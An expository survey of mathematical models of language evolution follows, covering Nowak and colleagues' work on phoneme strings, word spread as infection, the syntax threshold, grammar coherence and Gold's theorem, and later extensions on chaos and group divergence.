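Every human language builds its words from a small set of phonemes, the sounds that distinguish one word from another. Nowak, Krakauer and Dress first considered a language in which every possible string of a given length is a word. The similarity between two words is the product of the similarities between their sounds at each position. A word's total similarity to all the words is then the product of the corresponding totals for its sounds. The sum over the whole vocabulary also factorises, so if single sounds have a payoff of F, words of length l have a payoff of Fˡ.

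For the eleven sounds in the table, the payoff rises from 5.6 to 31 with two-sound words and to 174 with three-sound words. But a listener gets only 26 per cent of the 121 two-sound words right, and 13 per cent of the 1,331 three-sound words. The payoff still rises because it counts the objects conveyed and subtracts nothing for misunderstandings, so a higher payoff would not necessarily mean a better system for giving warnings.

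Plotkin and Nowak (2000), in *Language Evolution and Information Theory*, fixed this by letting the language use only some of the possible strings. If the words in use are different enough from each other, a slightly garbled word is still closer to the intended word than to any other. They took the mathematics from Claude Shannon, who founded information theory in 1948 with a study of messages sent through noisy channels. Phonemes correspond to Shannon's alphabet, words to his codewords, and confusion between phonemes to channel noise.

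Every noisy channel has a capacity C, the highest rate at which it can carry information reliably. Shannon's noisy coding theorem concerns any rate R below C. For such a rate there is a sequence of codes in which

- the codewords of length l number about 2^(Rl), and
- the probability of misunderstanding one is at most Ae^(−Bl), where A and B are constants that depend on the channel and the rate.

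The vocabulary can grow exponentially with word length while errors become exponentially rarer. A language with n words and an average error of e conveys n(1 − e) objects, which is the payoff F in the language game. Longer words can therefore raise the payoff without limit. In 1961 Jacob Wolfowitz proved the theorem's converse, that if the vocabulary grows faster than the capacity allows, the probability of error approaches 1 as words get longer.

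Plotkin and Nowak illustrated the argument with three phonemes, *a*, *m* and *p*, which allow nine two-sound words. Their speakers use three of them: *pa* for father, *ma* for mother and *mm* for food. The payoff is 1.96 out of 3 if listeners interpret what they hear in proportion to how likely each word was to produce it, and 2.35 if they always choose the likeliest word. A listener who hears *mp* should take it for *mm*, since in this example *p* is easier to confuse with *m* than with *a*. The capacity of the three phonemes is about 0.80, so each added sound can multiply a reliable vocabulary by about 1.7, compared with 3 if every string were used.

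Plotkin and Nowak also let the listening rule evolve in a population of 50 over 5,000 generations, while holding the speakers' words and the confusion fixed. Offspring inherited the parent's listening rule, and a few had small random changes. The average payoff climbed from 1.96 towards 2.35 as selection improved how listeners guessed. Plotkin and Nowak did not simulate the step from single sounds to strings, so the claim that selection drove it rests on the difference in payoff between the two.

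Shannon's theorem guarantees that good codes exist, but not that a population would arrive at one. His proof picks the words at random. Real vocabularies contain many pairs, such as *bat* and *pat*, that differ only in one similar sound. A code built only to resist noise would avoid such pairs. Plotkin and Nowak do not expect words to lengthen forever, because long words are harder to memorise and slow down communication.

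### Words that spread like infections

Combining sounds into strings lets listeners tell many words apart, but people still have to learn those words. In models where each child learned from one parent, vocabularies were limited to a few hundred words unless children were implausibly accurate. *The Basic Reproductive Ratio of a Word* (Nowak, 2000) modeled people learning from many others, using the same mathematics that describes the spread of infectious disease.

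Let x be the share of people who know a certain word, and let time run in average lifetimes. Over a lifetime, a person hears b words that could be learned. The word in question makes up a share φ of what its knowers say, and a hearer memorises it with probability q each time. Someone who doesn't know the word therefore picks it up at the rate bqφx, because only a share x of speakers use it. People who don't know it make up 1 − x of the population. Knowers die at rate 1 per lifetime, and newborns know no words. Together these give

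dx/dt = Rx(1 − x) − x, with R = bqφ.

R is the basic reproductive ratio of the word, the average number of people who learn it from one person who knows it while the word is still rare. Epidemiologists use the same quantity for a disease. If R is below 1, people who know the word die faster than new learners replace them, and the word disappears. If R is above 1, the share x of people who know the word stops growing when R(1 − x) = 1, so it settles at 1 − 1/R. Half the population knows a word with R = 2, and nine-tenths know a word with R = 10.

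Nowak also wrote R as the number of teachers a person has times the chance of learning the word from each. With only one teacher, R cannot exceed 1. A new word can then survive only through the advantage it brings in communication, and only if enough people already know it. In one simulation, 100 people began with ten words and children learned each of their parent's words 95 per cent of the time. After 500 generations, three words were left. With two teachers, a word that almost nobody knows can spread if the chance of learning it from each teacher is above one half. In a second simulation, Nowak gave ten words learning chances ranging from 25 to 75 per cent, and after 50 generations only the five with R above 1 remained.

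For a language to keep n words, its rarest word must have R above 1, which means a frequency above 1/(bq). If all words were equally common, a language could hold bq words. Real word frequencies roughly follow Zipf's law, by which the second most common word is half as frequent as the first, the third a third as frequent, and so on. The rarest of n words then has a frequency of about 1/(n(ln n + 0.577)), and the largest possible lexicon satisfies

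n(ln n + 0.577) = bq.

If people have a one in ten chance of memorising a word each time they hear it, each person needs to hear about 5,000 words to keep a lexicon of 100 words in circulation, about a million for 10,000 and about 12 million for 100,000. Nowak calculated that a lexicon of 100,000 words requires hearing roughly one word every ten seconds of childhood, but he took childhood to last 10⁸ seconds, or just over three years. Over the waking hours of sixteen years, one word every half minute is enough. The model can therefore accommodate vocabularies of realistic size.

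At the limit, the word of rank i has R = n/i, and the share of people who know it is 1 − i/n. Almost everybody knows the most common words, almost nobody knows the rarest, and the average person knows half of the lexicon. The formula assumes that words are independent, though people surely memorise *unhappy* more easily once they know *happy*. Nowak acknowledged this simplification and called the paper a first step.

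Nowak took Zipf's law as an observation and noted that even a random source of letters and spaces produces it. In *Least Effort and the Origins of Scaling in Human Language* (2003), Ramon Ferrer i Cancho and Ricard Solé proposed an explanation that Zipf had suggested. Speakers save effort by using a few words for everything, whereas listeners do so if every word has one meaning. Ferrer i Cancho and Solé represented a language as a table of links between signals and objects, and a program altered the links to reduce a weighted sum of the two efforts. The language collapsed to almost a single word when the speaker's effort had the most weight, and nearly every object had its own word when the listener's did. Zipf's law appeared at the abrupt transition between these two states.

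On this account, the rare words that make a large lexicon so hard to maintain result from a compromise between speakers and listeners. Nowak's payoff includes no such compromise, because speaking takes no effort in his models. The least-effort model produces Zipf's law only if the weighting is close to the transition, and it doesn't explain what would keep it there. It also has no time scale, because the program's steps are a search for the language that takes the least effort, with no learners who are born and die.

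The infection equation does have one. For a word with R = 2, it becomes dx/dt = x(1 − 2x), and the time needed to go from a share x₀ to a share x₁ is

t = ln [ x₁(½ − x₀) / (x₀(½ − x₁)) ].

The word's rise from 1 per cent to 45 per cent, which is nine-tenths of its final share of one half, takes ln 441, or about 6.1, lifetimes. If a lifetime averages 50 years, that is about three centuries. But the pace depends heavily on R, because a rare word's share grows at a rate of R − 1 per lifetime. A word with R = 10 gets from 1 per cent to nine-tenths of its final share in about three-quarters of a lifetime, while a word with R = 1.1 needs about 43 lifetimes.

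Births and deaths matter in this calculation only because newborns have to learn every word. Nowak compared versions in which good communicators had more children, more pupils, both or neither, and in all four a rare word could spread when R was above 1. A word spreads faster when people talk more, use it more often and remember it more easily. A common expression in a talkative community can therefore spread within a single lifetime.

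### The syntax threshold

If every message needs its own word, the size of the lexicon limits how many things people can talk about. In *The evolution of syntactic communication*, Nowak, Plotkin and Jansen (2000) asked when it is advantageous to assemble messages from parts. They imagined a group that talks about events, each consisting of an object and an action, such as a lion running. Non-syntactic speakers have a separate signal for each event, while syntactic speakers have a noun for each object and a verb for each action.

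Suppose there are n objects and n actions, and a share p of the n² combinations matter. For example, lions run and monkeys sleep, but rocks do neither. Let q_w be the probability of memorising a whole-event signal after one encounter, and q_s the probability of memorising a noun or a verb. The probability q_s should be slightly lower, because the learner also has to remember whether the word is a noun or a verb. Two people can communicate about an event if both know its signal, or both know its noun and verb.

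The comparison comes down to how many people lack the words they need:

- With one signal per event, pn² signals share the learner's attention. Each has R = bq_w/(pn²), and a share 1/R = pn²/(bq_w) of people don't know it.
- With nouns and verbs, each learning event teaches one or the other. Each noun and each verb has R = bq_s/(2n), and a share 2n/(bq_s) of people don't know it.
- A sentence fails if either word is missing. This doesn't quite double the failures, because the same people, mostly the young, tend to lack both. When R is large, the share who lack at least one of the two words is one and a half times as large, or 3n/(bq_s).

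Sentences do better when 3n/(bq_s) is less than pn²/(bq_w), which means

n > 3q_w/(p q_s).

The condition no longer depends on b, the amount people hear. If a quarter of the combinations matter and both kinds of signal are equally easy to memorise, sentences do better than single words when there are more than 12 nouns and 12 verbs. The threshold would be 8 of each if only the number of words to learn mattered, but it is 12 because a speaker needs two words where one would otherwise be enough. A language with a very large number of nouns needs only slightly more than 8 verbs.

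The table gives the equations' results for p = ¼, q_w = q_s = 0.1 and b = 10,000. The last two columns show the probability that two people can communicate about an event that matters.

| Nouns, and as many verbs | Events that matter | One signal per event | Noun and verb |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | 16 | 97% | 95% |
| 12 | 36 | 93% | 93% |
| 20 | 100 | 81% | 88% |
| 40 | 400 | 36% | 78% |
| 60 | 900 | 1% | 68% |

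Near the threshold, syntax makes little difference. It becomes a large advantage only when there are too many events for people to learn a signal for each. Sentences also let people discuss events that nobody has described to them. Plotkin and Nowak calculate that a population can maintain up to (bq_s)²/4 two-word sentences, which can be far more than the b messages a person hears in a lifetime.

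When memory is equal, the condition can also be written as np > 3, where np is the average number of relevant events in which each noun or verb occurs. If every object goes with only one or two actions, sentences never have an advantage, however large the repertoire. Plotkin and Nowak suggest that many animals understand the world in terms of objects and actions but have too few things worth communicating for syntax to evolve. In human ancestors, they think, social life increased the number of topics. They have no measurements of p or np for any species, so the suggestion remains untested.

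### How combined signals could begin

Scott-Phillips and Blythe (2013), in *Why is combinatorial communication rare in the natural world*, object that the threshold doesn't match what animals do. Wild chimpanzees have a large repertoire of gestures, well above the threshold by their reading, but don't combine them into new messages. Putty-nosed monkeys have two alarm calls, a "pyow" for leopards and a "hack" for eagles. When a monkey gives both together, the group tends to move to a new place instead of climbing up or down.

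The counterexamples are weaker than they look. Having more than five signals, the figure Scott-Phillips and Blythe cite, isn't enough to give syntax an advantage, because the threshold depends on how often the same parts recur in different messages. A chimpanzee could have dozens of gestures whose meanings have no parts in common. The monkeys' combined call also differs from a sentence. "Lion running" is about both lions and running, whereas "pyow–hack" means something that neither call means alone. Scott-Phillips and Blythe count a combination only if its effect differs from the sum of its parts' effects, and they mention experiments suggesting that the monkeys treat "pyow–hack" as a third, separate call.

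Their more damaging criticism is that Nowak, Plotkin and Jansen compare the payoffs of two finished systems without explaining how the first combined signal could arise. Scott-Phillips and Blythe model this first stage, when individuals can also do nothing. As in pooling, neither a new call nor a new response gains anything on its own. Here each also lowers the payoff, so a new signal normally needs an outside trigger. For instance, animals may have urinated out of fear at the edge of familiar territory. Once others began to treat the smell as information, the first animals would have gained from leaving it on purpose.

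A combined signal can arise when two existing signals happen to be given together. If a leopard and an eagle are both nearby, monkeys may give both calls, and a listener that leaves the area may do better than one that climbs. Once listeners respond in this way, callers can use the pair to get the group moving for some other reason, such as a lack of food. This can happen only if the two calls together reveal something useful that neither reveals alone, and if a separate new call for the same purpose is not a stable alternative. Scott-Phillips and Blythe conclude that combined signals should be rare, even where they would be useful.

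They attribute human language to our ability to work out what other people intend. One of their examples is Karen, a deaf child of hearing parents who had no conventional sign language. She pointed at a jar of soap bubbles and immediately made a twisting gesture, and the adult understood that she wanted the jar opened. If the adult had just failed to open it, the same gestures could have been a joke about the failure. Karen combined the two gestures in a single exchange, whereas selection would rarely produce such a combination among monkeys.

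They make this part of their argument in words, because they modelled only signals that work by fixed associations. Karen's partner was an adult who already spoke a language full of combinations, so the example can't show how two people without any language would fare. But it does suggest that the syntax threshold is narrower than its name implies. The threshold is the point at which a population would keep a combined system rather than a list of whole signals, but creatures that infer intentions may need no evolutionary time to invent a combined system.

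A listener must also be able to break a combined signal into its parts. Nowak, Plotkin and Jansen assume this when they let people learn each noun and verb separately. Freeborn (2025), in *Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games*, shows that listeners in standard signalling games don't do this. In his example, a professor wears a red dress, a blue dress, a red suit or a blue suit. One sender indicates the type of garment and another the colour, and a receiver learns from success which pair of messages goes with which outfit. After many rounds the receiver is always right. Then the second sender replaces "red" with "rouge", a word the receiver doesn't know.

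Someone who understood the parts would still know from "dress, rouge" that the professor is wearing a dress. The standard receiver gets no information from this message, because it has learned four separate pairs and "dress, rouge" isn't one of them. On average, it loses one of the two bits it used to get from each message, twice what a receiver that understood the parts would lose.

Freeborn's simplest remedy is a receiver that learns what goes with "dress" and what goes with "red" separately and adds up the evidence. If it then chooses in proportion to the evidence, it is right only half the time, because the blue dress and the red suit each match one word and so get half as much evidence as the red dress. A receiver that strongly favours the option with the most evidence learns the code and loses only half a bit after the switch. Freeborn notes that human participants in similar experiments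 readily reuse parts of signals in new combinations, so the difficulty lies with the simulated learners.

Because a modest change in the learning rule is enough, it seems reasonable to assume that people learn nouns and verbs separately. Freeborn's example also shows that the threshold calculation overstates a disadvantage of syntax. In the calculation, a listener who knows "lion" but not "running" gains nothing from the sentence, although knowing that someone is talking about a lion is often what matters most. If partly understood sentences earned some payoff, syntax would become advantageous with fewer than 12 nouns and 12 verbs.

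## 2001 to 2004: how accurately children must learn for a grammar to persist

Speakers also need rules for combining nouns and verbs. For example, English speakers put a verb before its object, while Japanese speakers put it after. A grammar consists of many such rules. Children work out their community's grammar from the sentences they hear, mostly without being taught, and they sometimes get it wrong. If they made mistakes too often, each generation would end up using many different grammars and people would stop understanding one another.

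In 2001 Nowak and Komarova, together with the computer scientist Partha Niyogi, calculated how accurately children must learn a grammar for it to persist. Niyogi and Robert Berwick of MIT had already derived a model of how languages change from a model of how individuals acquire a grammar, in *A Dynamical Systems Model for Language Change*. The 2001 work combined learning with the payoffs of the language game.

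### The language dynamical equation

Komarova, Niyogi and Nowak (2001), in *The Evolutionary Dynamics of Grammar Acquisition*, assume that each child acquires one of n candidate grammars, G₁ to Gₙ. A grammar is a set of sentences paired with meanings. The overlap aᵢⱼ is the probability that someone with grammar Gᵢ says a sentence that someone with Gⱼ understands, so aᵢᵢ is 1. As in the vocabulary game, the payoff is the average of the overlaps in both directions, Fᵢⱼ = ½(aᵢⱼ + aⱼᵢ).

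The language dynamical equation describes how the share of each grammar changes:

dxⱼ/dt = Σᵢ xᵢ fᵢ Tᵢⱼ − φ xⱼ.

- xⱼ is the share of the population that uses grammar Gⱼ.
- fᵢ = Σₖ xₖFᵢₖ is the average payoff of people who use Gᵢ, if everybody talks to everybody equally often. People have children in proportion to this payoff.
- Tᵢⱼ is an entry in the learning matrix, the probability that a child whose parent uses Gᵢ acquires Gⱼ. The sum therefore counts all the children who end up with Gⱼ, whatever their parents use.
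- φ = Σᵢ xᵢfᵢ is the average payoff of the population. Subtracting φxⱼ keeps the shares adding up to 1. φ is also the linguistic coherence, the probability that one member of the population is understood by another.

If children never make mistakes, this is the replicator equation. With mistakes, it is the replicator-mutator equation.

Suppose there are only two grammars, and speakers of each understand half of what speakers of the other say. If 60 per cent speak G₁, then f₁ = 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. Likewise, f₂ is 0.7 and φ is 0.76. If children always acquire their parent's grammar, the share of G₁ grows at a rate of 0.6 × (0.8 − 0.76) = 0.024.

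If one child in ten acquires the wrong grammar, G₁ keeps nine-tenths of its own children (0.9 × 0.48 = 0.432) and gains a tenth of the other children (0.1 × 0.28 = 0.028). Subtracting 0.6 × 0.76 = 0.456 gives a growth rate of 0.004 for its share, one-sixth of the rate without learning errors. The majority eventually settles at 72 per cent. If accuracy is 85 per cent instead of 90, the rate is −0.006, and the population returns to an even split. In this example, the majority can persist only if accuracy exceeds 87.5 per cent.

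### The coherence threshold

Suppose there are very many grammars, and every pair has the same overlap a. The learning accuracy q is the probability that a child acquires the parent's grammar. A child who makes a mistake is equally likely to acquire any of the other grammars, because they all overlap equally with the parent's.

Suppose a share X of the population uses one grammar, and the rest are spread so thinly across the other grammars that each has almost no speakers.

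- People who use the dominant grammar understand each other fully and everyone else with probability a, so their payoff is f = a + (1 − a)X.
- Everyone else has a payoff of about a, because they almost never meet anyone with their own grammar.
- The average payoff is φ = Xf + (1 − X)a = a + (1 − a)X².

The dominant grammar loses a fraction 1 − q of its children. It gains almost none from other people's mistakes, because those scatter over all the grammars. Its share therefore holds steady when qf = φ, which gives

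q = [a + (1 − a)X²] / [a + (1 − a)X].

The table shows the accuracy that each share requires when a is 0.5.

| Share of the dominant grammar | Payoff of its speakers | Average payoff | Accuracy needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 0.525 | 0.501 | 95% |
| 10% | 0.550 | 0.505 | 92% |
| 25% | 0.625 | 0.531 | 85% |
| 41% | 0.707 | 0.586 | 83% |
| 60% | 0.800 | 0.680 | 85% |
| 80% | 0.900 | 0.820 | 91% |
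| 95% | 0.975 | 0.951 | 98% |

If accuracy is below 83 per cent, no share holds steady, and any dominant grammar loses speakers until all the grammars are equally rare. To find this minimum for any a, rearrange the condition as

(1 − a)X² − q(1 − a)X + a(1 − q) = 0.

This quadratic has a solution only if q²(1 − a) ≥ 4a(1 − q). The smallest q that satisfies the inequality is the coherence threshold:

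q = 2√a / (1 + √a).

The threshold rises from 48 per cent at an overlap of 0.1 to 97 per cent at an overlap of 0.9. When grammars are very similar, having the majority grammar brings little advantage, so selection can make up for only a few errors.

The shared grammar appears abruptly. At the threshold its share is √a/(1 + √a), or 41 per cent when a is 0.5, and coherence jumps from 0.50 to 0.59. Smaller shares are not stable because people with a rare grammar seldom meet each other and so gain little from it. When nearly everybody uses a grammar, its speakers can't do much better than the average. The advantage that offsets learning errors is therefore greatest at intermediate shares.

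*From Quasispecies to Universal Grammar* (Nowak, 2002) compares the coherence threshold to a limit that Manfred Eigen and Peter Schuster found for the first self-copying molecules. If copying is too inaccurate, selection cannot preserve a genetic sequence, however well it replicates. As a rule of thumb, a genome can't have many more bases than one divided by the error rate per base. Some viruses, for example, make about one error per 10,000 bases and have genomes about 10,000 bases long. In Eigen and Schuster's model, the best sequence keeps its advantage even when it is rare, so its share declines smoothly to zero as copying gets worse, whereas a grammar's advantage depends on how many people use it, so its share can drop abruptly from 41 per cent.

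The table also shows that at 85 per cent accuracy a grammar has two equilibrium shares, a stable one at 60 per cent of the population and an unstable one at 25 per cent. A grammar with more than a quarter of the population grows to 60 per cent, and one with less disappears into the mixture. The coherence threshold is thus the accuracy needed to keep a common grammar. Establishing one from an even mixture is harder, because the mixture breaks up only when accuracy exceeds roughly 1 − (1 − a)/(an), which is 99 per cent for 100 grammars that overlap by half. Between 83 and 99 per cent, the outcome depends on where the population starts. *Bifurcation Analysis of the Fully Symmetric Language Dynamical Equation* (Mitchener 2002) analyses this symmetric case in full.

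These figures assume that communication alone determines how many children people have. Komarova and colleagues add a background payoff f₀ for everything else in life, which replaces a in the formula with (a + f₀)/(1 + f₀). If the rest of life matters fifty times as much as perfect communication, the threshold for half-overlapping grammars rises from 83 to 99.75 per cent, so at most one child in 400 may get the grammar wrong. The lower threshold is more plausible if grammars spread culturally, because then, as with vocabularies, the rest of life doesn't dilute the payoff.

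### How many sentences a child must hear

Accuracy depends on how much a child hears and how well the child uses it. Komarova and colleagues analysed two artificial learners, one that needs almost no memory and one that remembers everything it hears.

The memoryless learner starts with a randomly chosen grammar and keeps it as long as the parent's sentences fit. When a sentence doesn't fit, the learner switches to another grammar at random, possibly one it has already rejected. It starts with a wrong grammar with probability (n − 1)/n. If its grammar is wrong, the next sentence reveals this with probability 1 − a, and the switch leads to the right grammar with probability 1/(n − 1). Once it has the right grammar, no sentence contradicts it. The accuracy after b sentences is therefore

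q = 1 − [(n − 1)/n] × [1 − (1 − a)/(n − 1)]ᵇ.

When the number of candidate grammars, n, is large, a child who hears b sentences has a chance of about e^(−(1−a)b/n) of learning the wrong grammar. With a = 0.5, the coherence threshold allows an error of at most 17.2 per cent, so e^(−b/2n) must be no more than 0.172. The child therefore needs at least about 3.5n sentences, or 350 for 100 grammars. An even mixture of 100 grammars breaks up by itself only if each child hears about 900.

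Because the error falls exponentially, a stricter standard requires only moderately more input. One error in 400 requires 12 sentences per grammar. Similarity between grammars is more costly. If any two grammars share 99 per cent of their sentences, a learner needs about 600 sentences per grammar, because most sentences fit the wrong grammar as well as the right one. (Less is at stake in that case, because people already understand 99 per cent of what others say.)

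The batch learner remembers all b sentences and then picks a grammar that fits every one of them. If several fit, it picks one of these at random. A given wrong grammar fits all the sentences with probability aᵇ. If the grammars overlap independently of each other, the accuracy is

q = [1 − (1 − aᵇ)ⁿ] / (n aᵇ).

With a = 0.5, the learner reaches the threshold when the average number of wrong grammars that still fit falls below about 0.39. Each sentence halves that number, so the learner needs log₂(n/0.39) sentences.

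| Candidate grammars | Sentences for the memoryless learner | Sentences for the batch learner |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 350 | 8 |
| 1,000 | 3,500 | 12 |
| 1,000,000 | 3,500,000 | 22 |

Many linguists describe grammars as settings of a fixed number of switches, or parameters, such as whether the verb comes before or after its object. With k independent switches, there are 2ᵏ grammars. For 20 switches, the memoryless learner needs about 3.7 million sentences, or 1,000 a day for ten years. For 30, it needs about a million a day over the same period. The batch learner needs only one or two more sentences than there are switches.

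Nowak and his co-authors expect human learners to fall somewhere between the two. That range is too wide to show much about how many grammars children can consider. That number also depends on how the grammars overlap. Suppose all the grammars share the same half of their sentences and the other half is unique to each. Then a single sentence from the unique half rules out all the wrong grammars, and a batch learner needs only three sentences to reach the threshold, however many grammars there are.

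Random overlaps produce the opposite result. In their 2002 review, Nowak and colleagues drew every overlap at random between 0 and 1 and gave each memoryless learner 100 sentences. One grammar predominated only if there were fewer than about 30 candidates. With more, all the grammars were about equally common, and coherence stayed near one half, which is the average overlap. The rule of 3.5 sentences per grammar predicts this limit well, because 100 sentences are enough for 100/3.5, or about 29, grammars.

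With random overlaps, the batch learner loses most of its advantage. The number of sentences it needs grows in proportion to the number of grammars, n, while the number the memoryless learner needs grows as n log n. Among 100 such grammars, the closest rival typically shares about 99 per cent of its sentences with the parent's grammar, so even a learner that remembers every sentence needs roughly a hundred to tell them apart. The amount of input a population needs therefore depends at least as much on how distinct the possible grammars are as on how well children remember. Nobody has measured the overlaps between the grammars that children could acquire.

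### Gold's theorem and universal grammar

The thresholds limit how many grammars children can choose from. The linguist Noam Chomsky had argued for such a limit because children in the same community reliably arrive at the same grammar, even though the sentences they hear are compatible with many. He called the innate restriction universal grammar. In their review, Nowak and colleagues went further and called universal grammar a logical necessity, based on a theorem that E. Mark Gold published in 1967.

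Gold imagined a learner who hears an endless list of sentences from a language. The sentences may come in any order and may repeat, as long as every sentence of the language appears at least once. The learner guesses the language after each sentence, and succeeds if from some point on the guess is correct and never changes. Gold proved that no learner can succeed with every language in a set that contains all finite languages and at least one infinite language.

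For example, suppose that language 1 contains only the sentence "ha", language 2 contains "ha" and "ha ha", and so on. An infinite language contains laughs of every length. An adversary repeats "ha" until the learner guesses language 1, as it eventually must if it can learn that language. The adversary then adds "ha ha" and repeats the two sentences until the learner guesses language 2, and continues in this way forever. The complete list contains laughs of every length, so it is a valid list of sentences from the infinite language, but the learner never stops changing its guess. A learner that guesses the infinite language early will fail on the finite ones, because nothing it hears can contradict that guess.

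The regular languages, the simplest class in Chomsky's hierarchy of grammars, include all the finite languages and many infinite ones, so no learner can learn every regular language, or every language in a broader class. Because a brain is a kind of learner, there must be languages that people can't learn. Nowak and colleagues define universal grammar as the theory of the languages that people can learn, and they use "innate" to mean anything in place before the child receives any data.

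With these definitions the argument is valid, but it doesn't settle whether people have inborn knowledge specifically about grammar, which Chomsky's critics dispute. If children used the same general abilities to learn about sentences, faces and tools, those abilities would still have limits, and the limits would count as universal grammar. Nowak and colleagues accept that the learning mechanism may be general, and say that the debate should be about the form of universal grammar, not its existence. They also extend the concept to animal communication, since every learning task requires some restriction.

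The theorem also assumes the worst case, in which an adversary picks sentences to mislead the learner. Suppose that a tenth of the sentences people say in the infinite laughing language have more than three laughs. A child who has heard 100 sentences, none with more than three laughs, can be almost certain that the language is language 3, because the infinite language would produce such a sample with probability 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000. The child must have some idea of how often people use the sentences of each language, but doesn't have to rule out any language in advance.

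Nowak and colleagues note that a learner of this kind can learn no more languages than Gold's learner if it must succeed however often the different sentences occur. It can learn more if the frequencies follow certain constraints. They say that such constraints act like "a probabilistic form of universal grammar", which broadens that concept further.

They also cite a result of the mathematicians Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis about learners who only have to get the language approximately right, and who hear which strings are not sentences as well as which are. Even for these learners, a fixed number of examples is enough to learn every language in a set only if the set is restricted. For example, three sentences can form eight different languages, depending on which of them are included. A child who considers all eight equally likely learns nothing from hearing the first sentence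 about whether the second belongs. A child who considers only two languages, one with the first two sentences and one with just the third, knows the whole language after hearing a single sentence.

A third child could consider all eight languages possible but those two much more likely than the rest. This child would generalise almost as well without ruling any language out. Nowak allows for this too, since universal grammar can contain infinitely many grammars if the child expects some to be more likely than others. According to learning theory, then, children must start with some bias. A critic of Chomsky could accept this and still hold that the bias comes from general abilities.

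The coherence threshold is a more specific claim than Gold's theorem because it involves a limited number of sentences and a whole population. It also requires a finite list of equally likely grammars, which the theorem doesn't provide. In *Population Dynamics of Human Language*, Komarova (2006) suggests that childhood is too short to learn a grammar from a very large set, although a larger set leaves more room for innovation.

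### Unequal grammars and uneven errors

Real grammars are not all equally similar, and a population can keep a distinctive grammar more easily. Komarova and colleagues started with a set of grammars that all overlapped by half, then lowered the chance that people who use G₂ understand a sentence of G₁ from 0.5 to 0.1. A child who heard G₁ could then rule out G₂ sooner, so G₁ could predominate with fewer sentences per child than the other grammars, and a population that used it was more coherent.

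They also drew all the overlaps among 20 grammars at random. As the number of sentences increased, one grammar after another became able to predominate, and some needed far more input than others. In this example, the mixed population changed smoothly into one with a dominant grammar. The abrupt jump in the symmetric case therefore results partly from treating all grammars alike, though most dominant grammars still appeared at a distinct threshold.

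In the symmetric case, the threshold accuracy approaches a constant as the number of grammars grows, because children who make mistakes are spread over more grammars. Komarova (2004), in *Replicator–mutator equation, universality property and population dynamics of learning*, proved that this also holds for random overlaps, under mild conditions on their distribution. If children learn every grammar with an error below some constant, at least one grammar in a typical set can predominate, however many grammars the set contains. For overlaps drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 in each direction, she estimated this constant at 8.7 per cent, so an accuracy of a little over 91 per cent is enough.

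The accuracy that a population needs doesn't depend on n, but a child must hear more sentences to reach that accuracy when n is larger.

The theorem treats the learning matrix as constant. Komarova thinks that children would probably learn a grammar exactly if everyone around them used it, and that most errors come from hearing several grammars. If so, errors would become rarer as a grammar spread, and a shared grammar would be easier to keep than the equation suggests.

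Komarova also found that when everybody talks to everybody and children learn perfectly, two grammars can coexist only if each group understands the other's grammar better than its own. This is hardly possible for ordinary languages. On this account, the world has many languages mainly because mountains, oceans and borders keep people apart.

### Cycles and chaos

In the symmetric model, a child who makes a mistake is equally likely to acquire any of the wrong grammars. *Chaos and language* (Mitchener and Nowak, 2004) showed how much this assumption matters. Its example has three grammars with equal payoffs, 0.88 between people with the same grammar and 0.2 between people with different ones. If children learned perfectly, the whole population would end up with one grammar and keep it. In the example, 79 per cent of children acquire their parent's grammar. Among the children of people who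 use G₁, 20 per cent acquire G₂ and only 1 per cent acquire G₃. When children of G₂ users make mistakes, they mostly acquire G₃, and when children of G₃ users do, they mostly acquire G₁.

The population then cycles endlessly from G₁ to G₂ to G₃ and back to G₁. If accuracy is the same but errors are split evenly between the two wrong grammars, the equation has a stable state in which 63 per cent of people use one grammar. Whether a grammar persists therefore depends on which wrong grammar children learn as well as on how often they make errors. When Mitchener and Nowak reduced the accuracy to 76 per cent and raised the rarer error to 4 per cent, the cycles shrank until the population settled into an even mixture of the grammars.

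They compare the cycle to a long-term pattern in how languages build words. Some languages use many short words with one piece of meaning each. Others attach several endings to a stem, each with its own meaning, and still others attach a single ending that combines several meanings. Languages tend to pass through these types in that order and then return to short words, as English is doing by losing its case endings.

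In the equation, one cycle of small swings around the even mixture takes about 25 population replacements, or roughly six centuries at 25 years per replacement. Mitchener and Nowak likewise think their oscillations are realistic over several centuries, while languages are mostly stable over a single century.

They then added two grammars, so that the population slowly moves out of the cycle into G₄, then to G₅ and finally back to G₁. They varied the accuracy with which children learn G₄ and G₅. At 75 per cent, the population repeats one loop. At 74.75 per cent, it alternates between two slightly different loops, and at 73.5 per cent, the movement is chaotic, meaning that it never repeats and tiny differences in the starting shares make long-term prediction impossible. Payoffs alone would have led to a stable population with any one of the five grammars, so the learning errors cause the chaos.

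Mitchener and Nowak's model shows that language change could be unpredictable even without wars, migrations or chance, but not that any real language is chaotic. They chose the model's parameters to produce chaos, and small changes in learning accuracy turn it into a regular cycle. Chance and contact with other languages could make change just as unpredictable.

### Small and divided populations

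The language dynamical equation describes an infinite population, in which chance plays no part. In *Language dynamics in finite populations*, Komarova and Nowak (2003) found that its results approximate finite populations very closely if good communicators have an advantage, although finite populations need slightly more accurate learning to stay coherent. If communication brings no advantage, only finite populations can become coherent, as in the vocabulary simulations with random learning.

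Nowak reports that in simulations of finite populations, one grammar predominates for a while before another replaces it. In the infinite-population model, by contrast, a dominant grammar persists unless something outside the model changes. Chance can therefore change a language even when no grammar is better than the others.

People also use language to show which group they belong to. Kauhanen (2020), in *Replicator–mutator dynamics of linguistic convergence and divergence*, used the same kind of equation to model two groups that can each use two variants, such as two pronunciations of a vowel. A variant does well in a group if it is common there, and even better if it is also rare in the other group. A parameter σ sets how much this contrast matters. Instead of only learning errors, the model includes a general rate μ at which people switch variants by mistake or innovation.

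When σ is 1 and μ is above 0.29, both groups use the two variants equally often. When μ is somewhat lower, the groups diverge, and one uses the first variant as often as the other uses the second. At rates as low as 0.13, the groups may either diverge or agree, depending on where they start.

Kauhanen compared this with Penelope Eckert's study of a Michigan high school in the 1980s. Students there identified as either "jocks", whose social life revolved around school activities, or "burnouts", who disliked school. A new pronunciation of the vowel in *cup*, with the tongue further back, was spreading. Jocks used it 43 per cent of the time and burnouts 59 per cent. Kauhanen estimated μ at 0.23 from experiments on how often American listeners confuse these vowels. At that rate, the model predicts that the groups diverge if σ is large enough.

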